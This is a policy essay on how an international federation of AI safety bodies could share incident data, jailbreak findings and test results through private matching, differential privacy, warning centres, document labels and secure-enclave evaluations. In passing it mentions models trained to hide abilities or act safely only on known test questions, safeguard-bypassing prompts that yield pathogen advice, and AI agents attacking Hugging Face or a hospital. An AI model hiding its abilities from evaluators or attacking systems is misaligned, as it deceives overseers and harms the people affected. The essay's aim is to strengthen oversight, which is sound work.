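A small example shows that the order doesn't matter. Suppose the address becomes the number 4, the secret powers are 3 and 5, and each result is reduced to its remainder after dividing by 23. Raising 4 to the power 3 leaves 18, and raising 18 to the power 5 leaves 3. In the other order, 4 to the power 5 leaves 12, and 12 to the power 3 also leaves 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work back to the secret powers.

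The two members learn how long each other's lists are. They will miss a suspect who uses a different address with each developer. The biggest weakness is that the method can't check whether an entry belongs on a list. A government could add a journalist's address to its list to find out whether the Europeans suspect the journalist. Members would have to limit the size of lists, link each entry to a case file and let an outside auditor check a sample.

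A match is personal data, so the institute needs a legal basis before it runs the comparison. It should also treat the disguised list as personal data, since it holds the originals. Private set intersection therefore makes a data-sharing arrangement easier to justify, but the institute still needs one.

### Publishing counts that hide each person

A federation will also want totals, such as how many users tried to get help with a pathogen last month. Exact totals can expose people. If a developer knows of 39 cases and suspects one more customer, a published count of 40 may confirm the suspicion. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count.

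The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person. A method M has ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but needs more noise.

With an epsilon of 0.5, including a person can make any result at most about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1 divided by epsilon, which is 2. The standard deviation is the square root of 2 times the scale, or about 2.8. A true count of 40 might be published as 38 or 43, and about 95% of the time the published figure will be within 6 of the true count.

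Repeated releases weaken the protection because the epsilons add up. Suppose the federation publishes the same count several times with fresh noise, and a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain person is included in the count.

| Releases | Total epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest the 10% suspicion can rise | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
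| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 15% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 times | 45% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 94% | 0.9 |

These are limits on the worst case, and most readers would learn much less. The US Census Bureau accepted a total epsilon of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting figures. Still, ten releases at an epsilon of 0.5 each give a far weaker guarantee than one, whether they come from one member or from ten members whose counts include the same person. The federation would therefore have to keep one running total of epsilon across all its members.

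It could keep the total epsilon for ten releases at 0.5 by giving each an epsilon of 0.05, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 28. Noise of that size is tolerable in a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 40 useless. Weapons cases are rare, so the method works worst for the figures that members most want to see. The noise must also be larger if one person can add several incidents to the count.

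### When an investigator needs the name

To investigate the user in the log, an investigator needs the name, the messages and the dates, in a form that a court will accept. Neither method would be enough. A private match could reveal that an American partner also suspects the account, but not what the user asked or who the contacts are. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether any particular person is in the data.

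The institute should therefore give the full file to the police in its own country and send its partners only a description of the technique, unless a partner needs a name to prevent immediate harm. Europol, the EU's police agency, has been able to exchange personal data with the United States under an agreement signed in 2002. Its 2017 agreement with China doesn't allow this. To exchange personal data with Kenya, the national police would probably have to use Interpol or a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months.

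## Sharing test results without exposing secrets

A description of a technique can be too dangerous to send even with all names removed. Suppose Britain's AISI tests an unreleased model and finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards and produces accurate advice on making a pathogen spread more easily. The test report then contains three kinds of secret. The model's design and launch date are commercial secrets. The prompt is a security secret, because anyone who learns it before the developer fixes the weakness can use it. The advice about the pathogen is hazardous knowledge, which would help an attacker even if the developer withdrew the model.

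| | Commercial secret | Security secret | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Design, weights, launch date | Unpatched weaknesses, classified tests | Findings that would help someone make a weapon |
| Who suffers from a leak | The developer | Users of the faulty system, or the government that wrote the test | The public |
| Who can agree to release it | The developer | Whoever has to fix the weakness, or the government that classified the test | Nobody, safely |
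| How long it stays sensitive | Until competitors catch up | Until most users have installed the fix, or the government retires the test | Indefinitely |
| Who else needs it | Few people | Defenders, quickly | A few specialists who work on countermeasures |

No single rule suits all of these. If members always asked the owner's permission before sharing results, commercial secrets would be safe, but a developer could hide an embarrassing flaw from the governments whose citizens it endangers. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but this wouldn't work for biological hazards, which a company can't fix with a patch. Limiting all results to a few cleared specialists would protect hazardous knowledge but leave hospitals running software that the specialists know is faulty.

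The sender therefore has to split a report before choosing who gets each part. In this example, the developer needs the exact prompt, a few biosecurity specialists may need the model's answers, and the other institutes need to know how serious the problem is. Some material can't be split because it is sensitive for more than one reason, and the stricter rule should then apply. For example, a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are commercially valuable, but a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it to cause harm.

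### What the British and American institutes might share

Institutes would like to exchange various kinds of material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions when a company plans to start training, collections of dangerous answers, and data about a model's inner workings. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the international network, now called NAAIMES.

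Thurnherr asks two questions about information that would be useful to share. Could it include sensitive or proprietary material? If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, although they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case.

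| Information | Benefit of sharing | Risk | Tentative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to set up and run an institute | Newer institutes develop faster | Low | Share |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move somewhere lax | Low | Share |
| Testing software, such as AISI's Inspect | More institutes can run tests | Low | Share |
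| Definitions of an AI incident | A later reporting system becomes easier to build | Low | Share |
| Unfinished safety research | Less duplicated work | It may reveal ways to make models more capable | Case by case |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Governments prepare from a common picture | They may show a criminal which model is worth stealing | Case by case |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can test for dangerous abilities | Attackers learn how to draw those abilities out | Case by case |
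| Test results, after the model's release | Trust, and agreement on what current models can do | Developers may object to the detail | Case by case |
| Cyber incidents at developers | Others can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Reports may expose weaknesses that thieves can use | Withhold |
| Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and training secrets | Other institutes could prepare or run their own tests | Leaks to competitors and hostile states, and loss of developers' trust | Withhold |

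These verdicts depend on how much the institutes need developers' goodwill. A company that sees its results circulate among ten governments may stop cooperating. Adan, Guest and Araujo also raised this risk in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, before the network first met in November 2024. Thurnherr expects the balance to shift if institutes gain the power to compel disclosure. The EU AI Office already has that power, so it has less to lose by sharing than AISI or CAISI does.

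The proposal is least convincing on pre-release test results. If the institutes withhold them, the other members learn about a dangerous model on the day their citizens can start using it. The institutes could send those members a one-sentence warning instead of the full results. Knowing that a model due next month is much better at finding software flaws would let them alert banks and hospitals, and the warning would reveal little that the developer won't soon advertise. Thurnherr's question about leaks also combines the risk that a finding can help a terrorist with the risk that it may only help a rival company catch up. A federation concerned with safety should give far more weight to terrorism.

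Sharing with one trusted ally also looks less dependable than it did in 2025. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI, which showed that even such an ally can lose access.

### A warning centre and a network of reviewers

Developers also have reason to share secrets with one another, because a weakness at one company often exists at the rest. Gekker and colleagues point out that a few companies hold most of the knowledge needed to recognise such weaknesses, and that a warning may be out of date within months. They propose an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, a kind of body through which banks, energy companies and hospitals already warn one another about cyberattacks. Members would report incidents, near misses and weaknesses, and the centre would send out advice quickly, even if incomplete. It would need tiers of access, limits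 on how recipients use the material, and legal protection for people who report in good faith. It would also need very strong security, since its files would describe the weak points of every leading developer. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and could profit from several of the paper's other recommendations.

*AI Integrity* (2026) names the members of its proposed centre as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, four cloud companies, and American agencies including the NSA and the FBI. Because the centre would be American, a foreign institute would get only what those agencies chose to release, and a European developer might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to the NSA. A federation could instead connect several regional centres through its secretariat, which would pass on warnings without moving the underlying files.

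The United States already has a clearing house for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA launched it in August 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. It checks reports, removes duplicates and sends valid ones into the system that CISA already used to coordinate repairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Companies must still report actual attacks through other channels, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. A federation should also keep reports of flaws separate from reports of attacks, because a flaw can stay secret until someone repairs it, but the victims of an attack need to know at once.

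A warning centre can't establish whether a developer's claim about a secret test is true. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for reviewers to check such claims at a machine-learning conference, where authors may state that a model is safe without showing how they tested it. Authors would publish any test that is safe to publish and show dangerous ones in confidence to reviewers at a secure host, such as a national AI institute. If even a confidential review is impossible, they could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. Governments could adopt the same restriction, so that a developer that let no outsider examine a test could not cite it to a member body as proof of safety.

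The hosts would form what Vishwarupe and colleagues call a federated colloquium:

- The conference sends each case to a host with the right expertise, so that authors can't look for a lenient one.
- Reviewers work in the host's secure environment and may not keep copies.
- A panel publishes 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim, with any caveats.
- A central panel compares a sample of these statements to check that the hosts apply the same standard.

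With several hosts, one government also couldn't end the reviews by cutting one institute's budget. But nobody has tried the scheme, and the proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle, with 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time for each. Governments would need answers about new models much faster than a conference does. They might also forbid a developer from showing its evidence to the best-qualified host if that host was abroad.

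### Labels and permission to pass things on

Recipients need to know who else may read what they receive. Computer-security teams show this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of document labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The labels are meant for sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

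| Label | Who may read the document | What a federation might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The individual recipients only | A prompt that defeats a current model's safeguards |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A short warning about an unreleased model |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it | Traces that a rogue agent leaves in a network |
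| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | Lessons from a near miss |
| Clear | Anyone | Testing standards |

The difference between the two amber labels matters for AI institutes. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines an organisation's clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from it, so an institute that helps protect hospitals could pass an amber warning to them. The labels have no legal force, and a court or a freedom-of-information law may override them. They are also too weak for hazardous knowledge, which should be shared through classified channels or not at all.

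A recipient who wants to share a document more widely than its label allows has to ask the source. Intelligence agencies call this originator control, and the Egmont Group's financial intelligence units follow a similar rule. This control makes cautious members more willing to share, but it can also delay a warning. If AISI shares a finding only with CAISI and nobody in London can be reached at 3 am, CAISI can't alert Singapore to an attack in progress.

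Intelligence agencies reduce this problem with a "tear line", which separates the full report from a version that omits sources and methods and that recipients may pass on freely. A federation could require a tear line in every warning. When a recipient asks to share anything else from the report, the federation could treat the sender's silence as consent after a few hours, as the United States and Liberia do with requests to board ships.

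A federation could also set tiers of access. Adan and colleagues would give core members all the network's shared resources, if they have strong cybersecurity, and less advanced members a selection. They suggest sharing methods for national-security tests only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Access should depend on a person's job as well as their country, because a virologist in a junior member state may need a finding that a trade official in a core member state doesn't.

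### Fifty years of confidential aviation reports

None of these rules help if people are afraid to report. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

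The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA pays for it but asked NASA to run it, because people would be reluctant to confide in the agency that punishes them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report voluntarily. A NASA analyst removes anything that could identify the sender, alerts the responsible organisation if the hazard needs attention, and puts the most useful reports in a public database.

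The immunity is limited. Under the rules in FAA (2021), the FAA can't use a report in enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, but it can act on what it learns from other sources. It may then record a violation even when a prompt report spares the pilot a penalty. Pilots lose this protection from penalties if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years, according to Rotor & Wing International. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

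The system received about 400 reports a month at the start, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. The total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, a quieter month, 8,846 reports came in and NASA issued 36 alerts, or roughly one for every 250 reports. The reports give analysts enough cases to notice the same mistake at different airports, but the totals don't measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose what to report. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

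Reports would be much harder to keep anonymous in frontier AI. Airline and air-taxi pilots alone sent 4,695 of the February reports. If only five companies could have sent a report, a random guess at the sender would be right one time in five, and a detail about the model or the date would often reveal which company it was. People could have identified the company whose agent attacked Hugging Face without seeing its name. An analyst could remove more detail, but readers would soon have little to learn from the report.

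The legal protection from punishment that Australia's review recommended doesn't depend on anonymity, so it would still work if everyone could guess which company had filed a report. The Trump administration is considering similar protection for critical infrastructure. Its AI task force met in November to discuss how operators could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

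Aviation's separation between NASA, which collects reports, and the FAA, which enforces the rules, would also apply to AI. AISI and CAISI can't fine anyone, so they could receive confidential reports more credibly than the EU AI Office, which can impose fines and would need to give the job to an independent body. Aviation's model best suits the many businesses that use AI agents, because a bank or hospital that reports a near miss is hard to pick out from thousands of others. An engineer at a frontier developer is easier to identify, so protection against dismissal matters more than removing their name from the report.

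### When competitors warn one another

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. Felstead (2025) observes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Forum has disclosed very little about how the sharing works. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

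Felstead argues that fear of competition law may deter companies from doing more, even when that fear is mistaken. American authorities published guidance in 2000 on when competitors may work together, but withdrew it in 2024. The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. A warning about poisoned training data is unlikely to harm customers, whereas exchanging launch dates could help companies avoid competing. An agreement to pause development is riskier still, because it restricts output, which is one of the main things competition law exists to prevent.

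The closest existing protection is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from antitrust claims and some other liability when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House has voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate was still deadlocked over its own version in early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

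Renewing the act might not be enough. *AI Integrity* warns that existing protections don't necessarily cover attacks peculiar to machine learning, such as data poisoning, and asks the Department of Homeland Security to cover them explicitly. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so other members would need matching rules. Each member's rules should list the information developers may exchange, such as details of attacks, failed safeguards and near misses, and exclude prices, customers and launch plans. It would be better for governments to order any joint pause, since companies that obey separate orders don't have to make an agreement with one another.

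### Testing a model without seeing it

In a test of an unreleased model, the developer wants to protect the weights and the evaluator wants to protect the questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide an ability, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Questions also leak into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. In the usual form of remote testing, the evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers, which protects the weights but shows the developer every question.

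A neutral intermediary could look at both sides' secrets and report the result. That requires no new technology, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that developers would have to give up some control and that everyone would need to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave replaces much of that trust with hardware. It is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that the computer's owner can't normally read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in roughly these steps:

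1. The developer or the evaluator rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip can hold. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
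4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive lines if a program confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The first trial, in 2024, brought together AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In place of secrets, they used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was loaded. The set-up hid the questions from Anthropic but did not hide AISI's testing code. The trial showed that a government and a company could both control a test, but it put no real secrets at risk. *Securing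 External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) said it was still unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

In 2026 Trask and colleagues repeated the exercise with real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, and ran it in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The evaluation non-profit AVERI tested it with unused questions from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. They do not report how safely Gemini answered.

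The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave's protections assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against its users, but here the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model. Google's own service also checked the chip's signature. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI accepted the arrangement despite these limits.

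Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the machine's memory, which a cloud provider has. A federation should therefore rent enclaves from a company that has no stake in the model and let both parties inspect the building.

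Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also far from the largest model of its time. Larger models need many chips working together, a setup Trask and colleagues have yet to try. An enclave suits a fixed list of questions but not an agent that has to browse the internet, because its secrecy depends on blocking outside connections. The evaluator also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get. If the questions concern weapons, the answers may be hazardous, and the evaluator then has to protect them.

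Both parties must approve each run, so a developer can refuse a test it expects to fail. Beers and Toner suggest legislation to require cooperation with important research. Even a perfect enclave would not have overcome the White House's objection to AISI testing new models first, because that objection did not depend on whether the weights were safe.

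## Choosing members while the United States and China compete

The White House objected to early British testing because the developers were American. A federation's founders should expect the United States and China to be similarly protective of their own developers when they consider membership.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

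President Trump, who rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, told the Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He asked international bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In February he had also objected that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back the use of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief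 urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main forum. He argued that exclusive technology blocs hurt smaller states, split technical standards until systems no longer work together, and force countries to take sides (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). He also invited more countries to join WAICO and said AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game", a line quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

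Each country's position helps its own exporters. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes an American policy of getting other countries to adopt American technology and standards. China sells cheaper models, many of them free to download, so it benefits if every country can choose its own supplier.

The signatories of the Call for Control wanted an international institution partly because development could move faster than governments could manage. They also asked for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, so that oversight would not widen the gap between rich and poor countries (President of the Republic of Finland). Secretary-General Guterres compared the task to that of Cold War nuclear rivals, who built channels to prevent misunderstandings. In ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he urges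 the leading countries to share information about new risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He fears a race to the bottom on safety if they don't.

Russia helped found WAICO but sounded closer to the United States on sovereignty. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus. Nobody in these debates objected to sharing methods, and even the United States had discussed an incident notification system with China. The dispute is over an international body that could check or restrain a developer.

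### Why a state may refuse a deal that helps it

A government may turn down a useful agreement because its rival would gain more from it. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco expressed it in 1988 with a short formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains from the deal, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much the state minds the difference between the two gains. U is how attractive the deal looks to the state once it accounts for that difference.

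Suppose joint work on testing methods would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, which has more to learn from it, and k is the weight a country gives to the difference between its own gain and the other's. If the United States cares only about its own gain, k is 0 and it values the deal at 3. If k is 1, it values the deal at 1 and still accepts. If k is 2, it values the deal at −1 and refuses, even though it gives up a gain of 3. China, with the same k of 2, values the deal at 9 and doesn't understand the objection.

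The value of k is higher when a rival could turn its gain into military strength. That is a reasonable fear with AI, and it explains why Washington worries about China more than about Canada. k is usually lower when many states of similar size are bargaining, because a state that refuses to deal with one partner falls behind all the states that accept. This effect is weaker in AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest. Fortune (2026) mentions the long-held belief that a pause in development would give China an advantage.

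The penalty disappears when W equals V, so the formula favors tasks that benefit both sides about equally. Warning others about an escaped AI agent might qualify. But governments have to guess these values, and each can exaggerate how much the other would gain.

How to overcome Washington's reluctance also depends on whether it comes from a high k or a low V. Trump's talk of keeping the lead suggests a high k, in which case a more balanced deal might win him over. His dismissal of the danger suggests a low V, meaning that he sees little to gain from a safety agreement. Rebalancing the deal would not change that, but evidence of danger might.

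### Allies, everyone or linked clubs

The case for a network of allies has four premises:

1. The most useful material, such as unpatched weaknesses and tests of weapons knowledge, does harm if it leaks.
2. Governments give such material only to recipients they trust to protect it.
3. Allies already have secure channels, cleared staff and agreements for sharing secrets.
4. Allies host enough of the leading developers to make the exchange worthwhile.

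The last premise is the weakest, because dangerous models and the people who use them aren't confined to allied countries. Hugging Face's co-founder told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because American models refused more of the defenders' requests. Allied institutes can download and test many Chinese models, but Beijing would have no duty to tell them about an incident at a Chinese developer. The network would also depend on continued American cooperation.

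Supporters of universal membership start from the harm instead:

1. An AI agent can damage a country that had no part in building it.
2. Any country left outside could become a base for developers or agents that the others restrict.
3. Governments follow rules more willingly when they helped to write them.
4. The UN already brings nearly every government together.

Guterres put the third premise to WAICO's founders in Shanghai: "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC (2026)). But giving every nation a seat often gives each one a veto. If the United States refuses any global regulator and Russia insists on consensus, a universal body could agree only on what its most reluctant member accepts. It would also be slow. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected to the Call, arguing that a worldwide agreement takes years while companies carry on, according to cash.ch's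 *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have.

A UN body would probably not be universal either. China keeps Taiwan out of the UN's agencies, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A network of technical bodies can be more flexible. For example, FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, has Taiwanese members.

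A federation could keep every country in by asking very little of its members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Someone would still have to check compliance with such a ban, which brings back the argument about verification.

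Linked clubs would leave the existing groups separate and connect them for a few purposes:

1. Governments that disagree about regulation still fear some of the same accidents.
2. Everyone needs to know about an attack in progress, but only a few specialists need the prompt that caused it.
3. NAAIMES and WAICO both exist, and neither the United States nor China will dissolve its own group into the other's.
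4. A common incident form and staffed contact points would be enough to carry urgent warnings between them.

The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow American-Chinese deal on incidents and the UN's own processes already moving forward at the same time. It thinks they might eventually come together at the UN.

The link between the two clubs could fail in a crisis. An official who receives a warning from the rival club may suspect a trick, or wait for permission from Washington or Beijing before forwarding it. Each club could also attract members by asking less of them, and a government that disliked one club's standards could claim to follow the other's. A firm duty to forward warnings within hours would help with the delay if the clubs rehearsed it, but would do little about lax standards.

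Linked clubs still look like the best choice for now, because they do not require the United States to change its mind about global regulation or China to retreat from WAICO. Their serious drawback is that neither club can inspect the other's developers. A federation should also keep its entrance test separate from alliances. If it admits any government that can compel reports and keep secrets, a rival can at least qualify, and the federation can give a reason other than politics when it refuses a government.

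### Two networks with one member in common

| | NAAIMES | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten, covering 35 countries because the EU counts as one | 29 countries |
| Legal form | Network of government bodies | Organisation founded by an agreement between states |
| Leading AI power | United States | China |
| African members | Kenya | Ten, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa |
| Main subject | The science of evaluation | Development, safety and governance |

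Kenya is the only country on both membership lists. Its place in NAAIMES is well documented, since AISI and the American standards agency both name it, but there is weaker evidence that it joined WAICO. A full list of the 29 founders appears in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by Supercar Blondie, an entertainment site best known for cars. Kenya's state broadcaster, KBC, carried a report of the signing that named six countries but not Kenya. The signatures on the agreement would show whether Kenya belongs to both.

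Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa are founding members of WAICO and also signed the Call for Control, so joining China's organisation hasn't stopped them from asking for stronger oversight. India belongs to neither network.

When Kenya joined the testing network in 2024, its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, hoped it would "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation" (KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Kenya could now help avoid that fragmentation by passing information between the two groups, but whether it is free to share each item depends on where the item came from.

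| What Kenya holds | Can it give this to the other network? |
|---|---|
| Published guidance or open testing software | Yes |
| Facts about an attack on a Kenyan hospital | Yes, within Kenyan privacy and security law |
| Another institute's confidential test result | Only if that institute agrees, and often the developer too |
| American technology under export control | Only with a licence if the destination requires one, even when the sender is in Nairobi |
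| Names from a European case file | Normally only with the sender's permission |
| A Chinese partner's unpublished findings | Only on the partner's terms, and Chinese law may stop them reaching Kenya at all |

Kenya is therefore most useful for reporting what happens on its own territory. If an agent attacks a hospital in Nairobi, Kenyan officials can warn both networks at once without asking either for permission. They can also forward the part of another member's warning that appears below the tear line, which is cleared for release.

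Labels on documents can't control how people use what they remember. A Kenyan official who has read a confidential American result could use it to steer a discussion in Shanghai without quoting it. Separate teams for the two networks would reduce that risk, though a small institute may not have enough staff. The other members would do better to ask Kenya to declare any duty to share information that it has accepted in WAICO, and to agree with it in writing on which information must stay within each network. Giving Kenya less information instead would punish the one country able to connect the two networks.

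### When rivalry reached technical bodies

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to give it most American technology. FIRST is a non-profit incorporated in the United States whose members warn one another about attacks and software flaws. Some of what they exchange could count as technology under American law. In September 2019, after consulting lawyers and officials, FIRST suspended Huawei, citing the export rules and expressing regret.

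Nobody had accused Huawei's response team of breaking FIRST's rules, but Huawei lost access to the forum's private discussions and its system for sharing data on malicious software. This also meant that the other members lost a routine way to communicate with a company whose equipment ran in telephone networks around the world.

In late May 2019, the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, and Chinese scientists protested. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules.

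American engineers had held back in standards committees that included Huawei for fear of breaking the rules, which threatened to let Huawei shape the standards without them. In June 2020 Commerce loosened the rules, allowing companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. It extended the exemption to other companies on the list in September 2022. But the exemption did not by itself restore the exchange of live attack data that Huawei had lost at FIRST.

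A federation incorporated in the United States would face the same problem with any Chinese member, and it would have no time to argue about the law during an emergency. It should be based in a country with narrower controls and get written exemptions for incident warnings before it admits anyone. Moving the headquarters isn't enough, because American rules still apply to controlled technology abroad and to American members wherever they meet.

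American membership is uncertain. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. In July 2025 it gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took a year to become final, in January 2026, but within a week of the decision American health officials had orders to stop working with the organisation. The WHO, whose largest funder had been the United States, cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their computer security.

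China has broken off technical contacts too. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

A treaty would not have prevented any of this. The WHO's notice period kept the United States formally a member after the working relationship had ended. A federation should therefore cap the share of its budget that any one member pays, keep copies of shared tools and records in several countries, and let individual experts stay in contact if their government leaves. The United States has stayed in NAAIMES through all these departures, perhaps because membership requires so little of it.

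### Signs that a body is splitting

A new name is an early but weak sign, because a body can change its name without changing its work. Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, the American one dropped "safety" that June, and the network did the same in December.

In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations, and gave it the job of promoting American-made AI as well as measuring it. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the wider scope, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). A tester that also promotes its country's products has a conflict of interest, and a foreign government has good reason to doubt its verdict on a Chinese model. The federation should require member bodies to report any change in their mandate and to let others repeat their tests.

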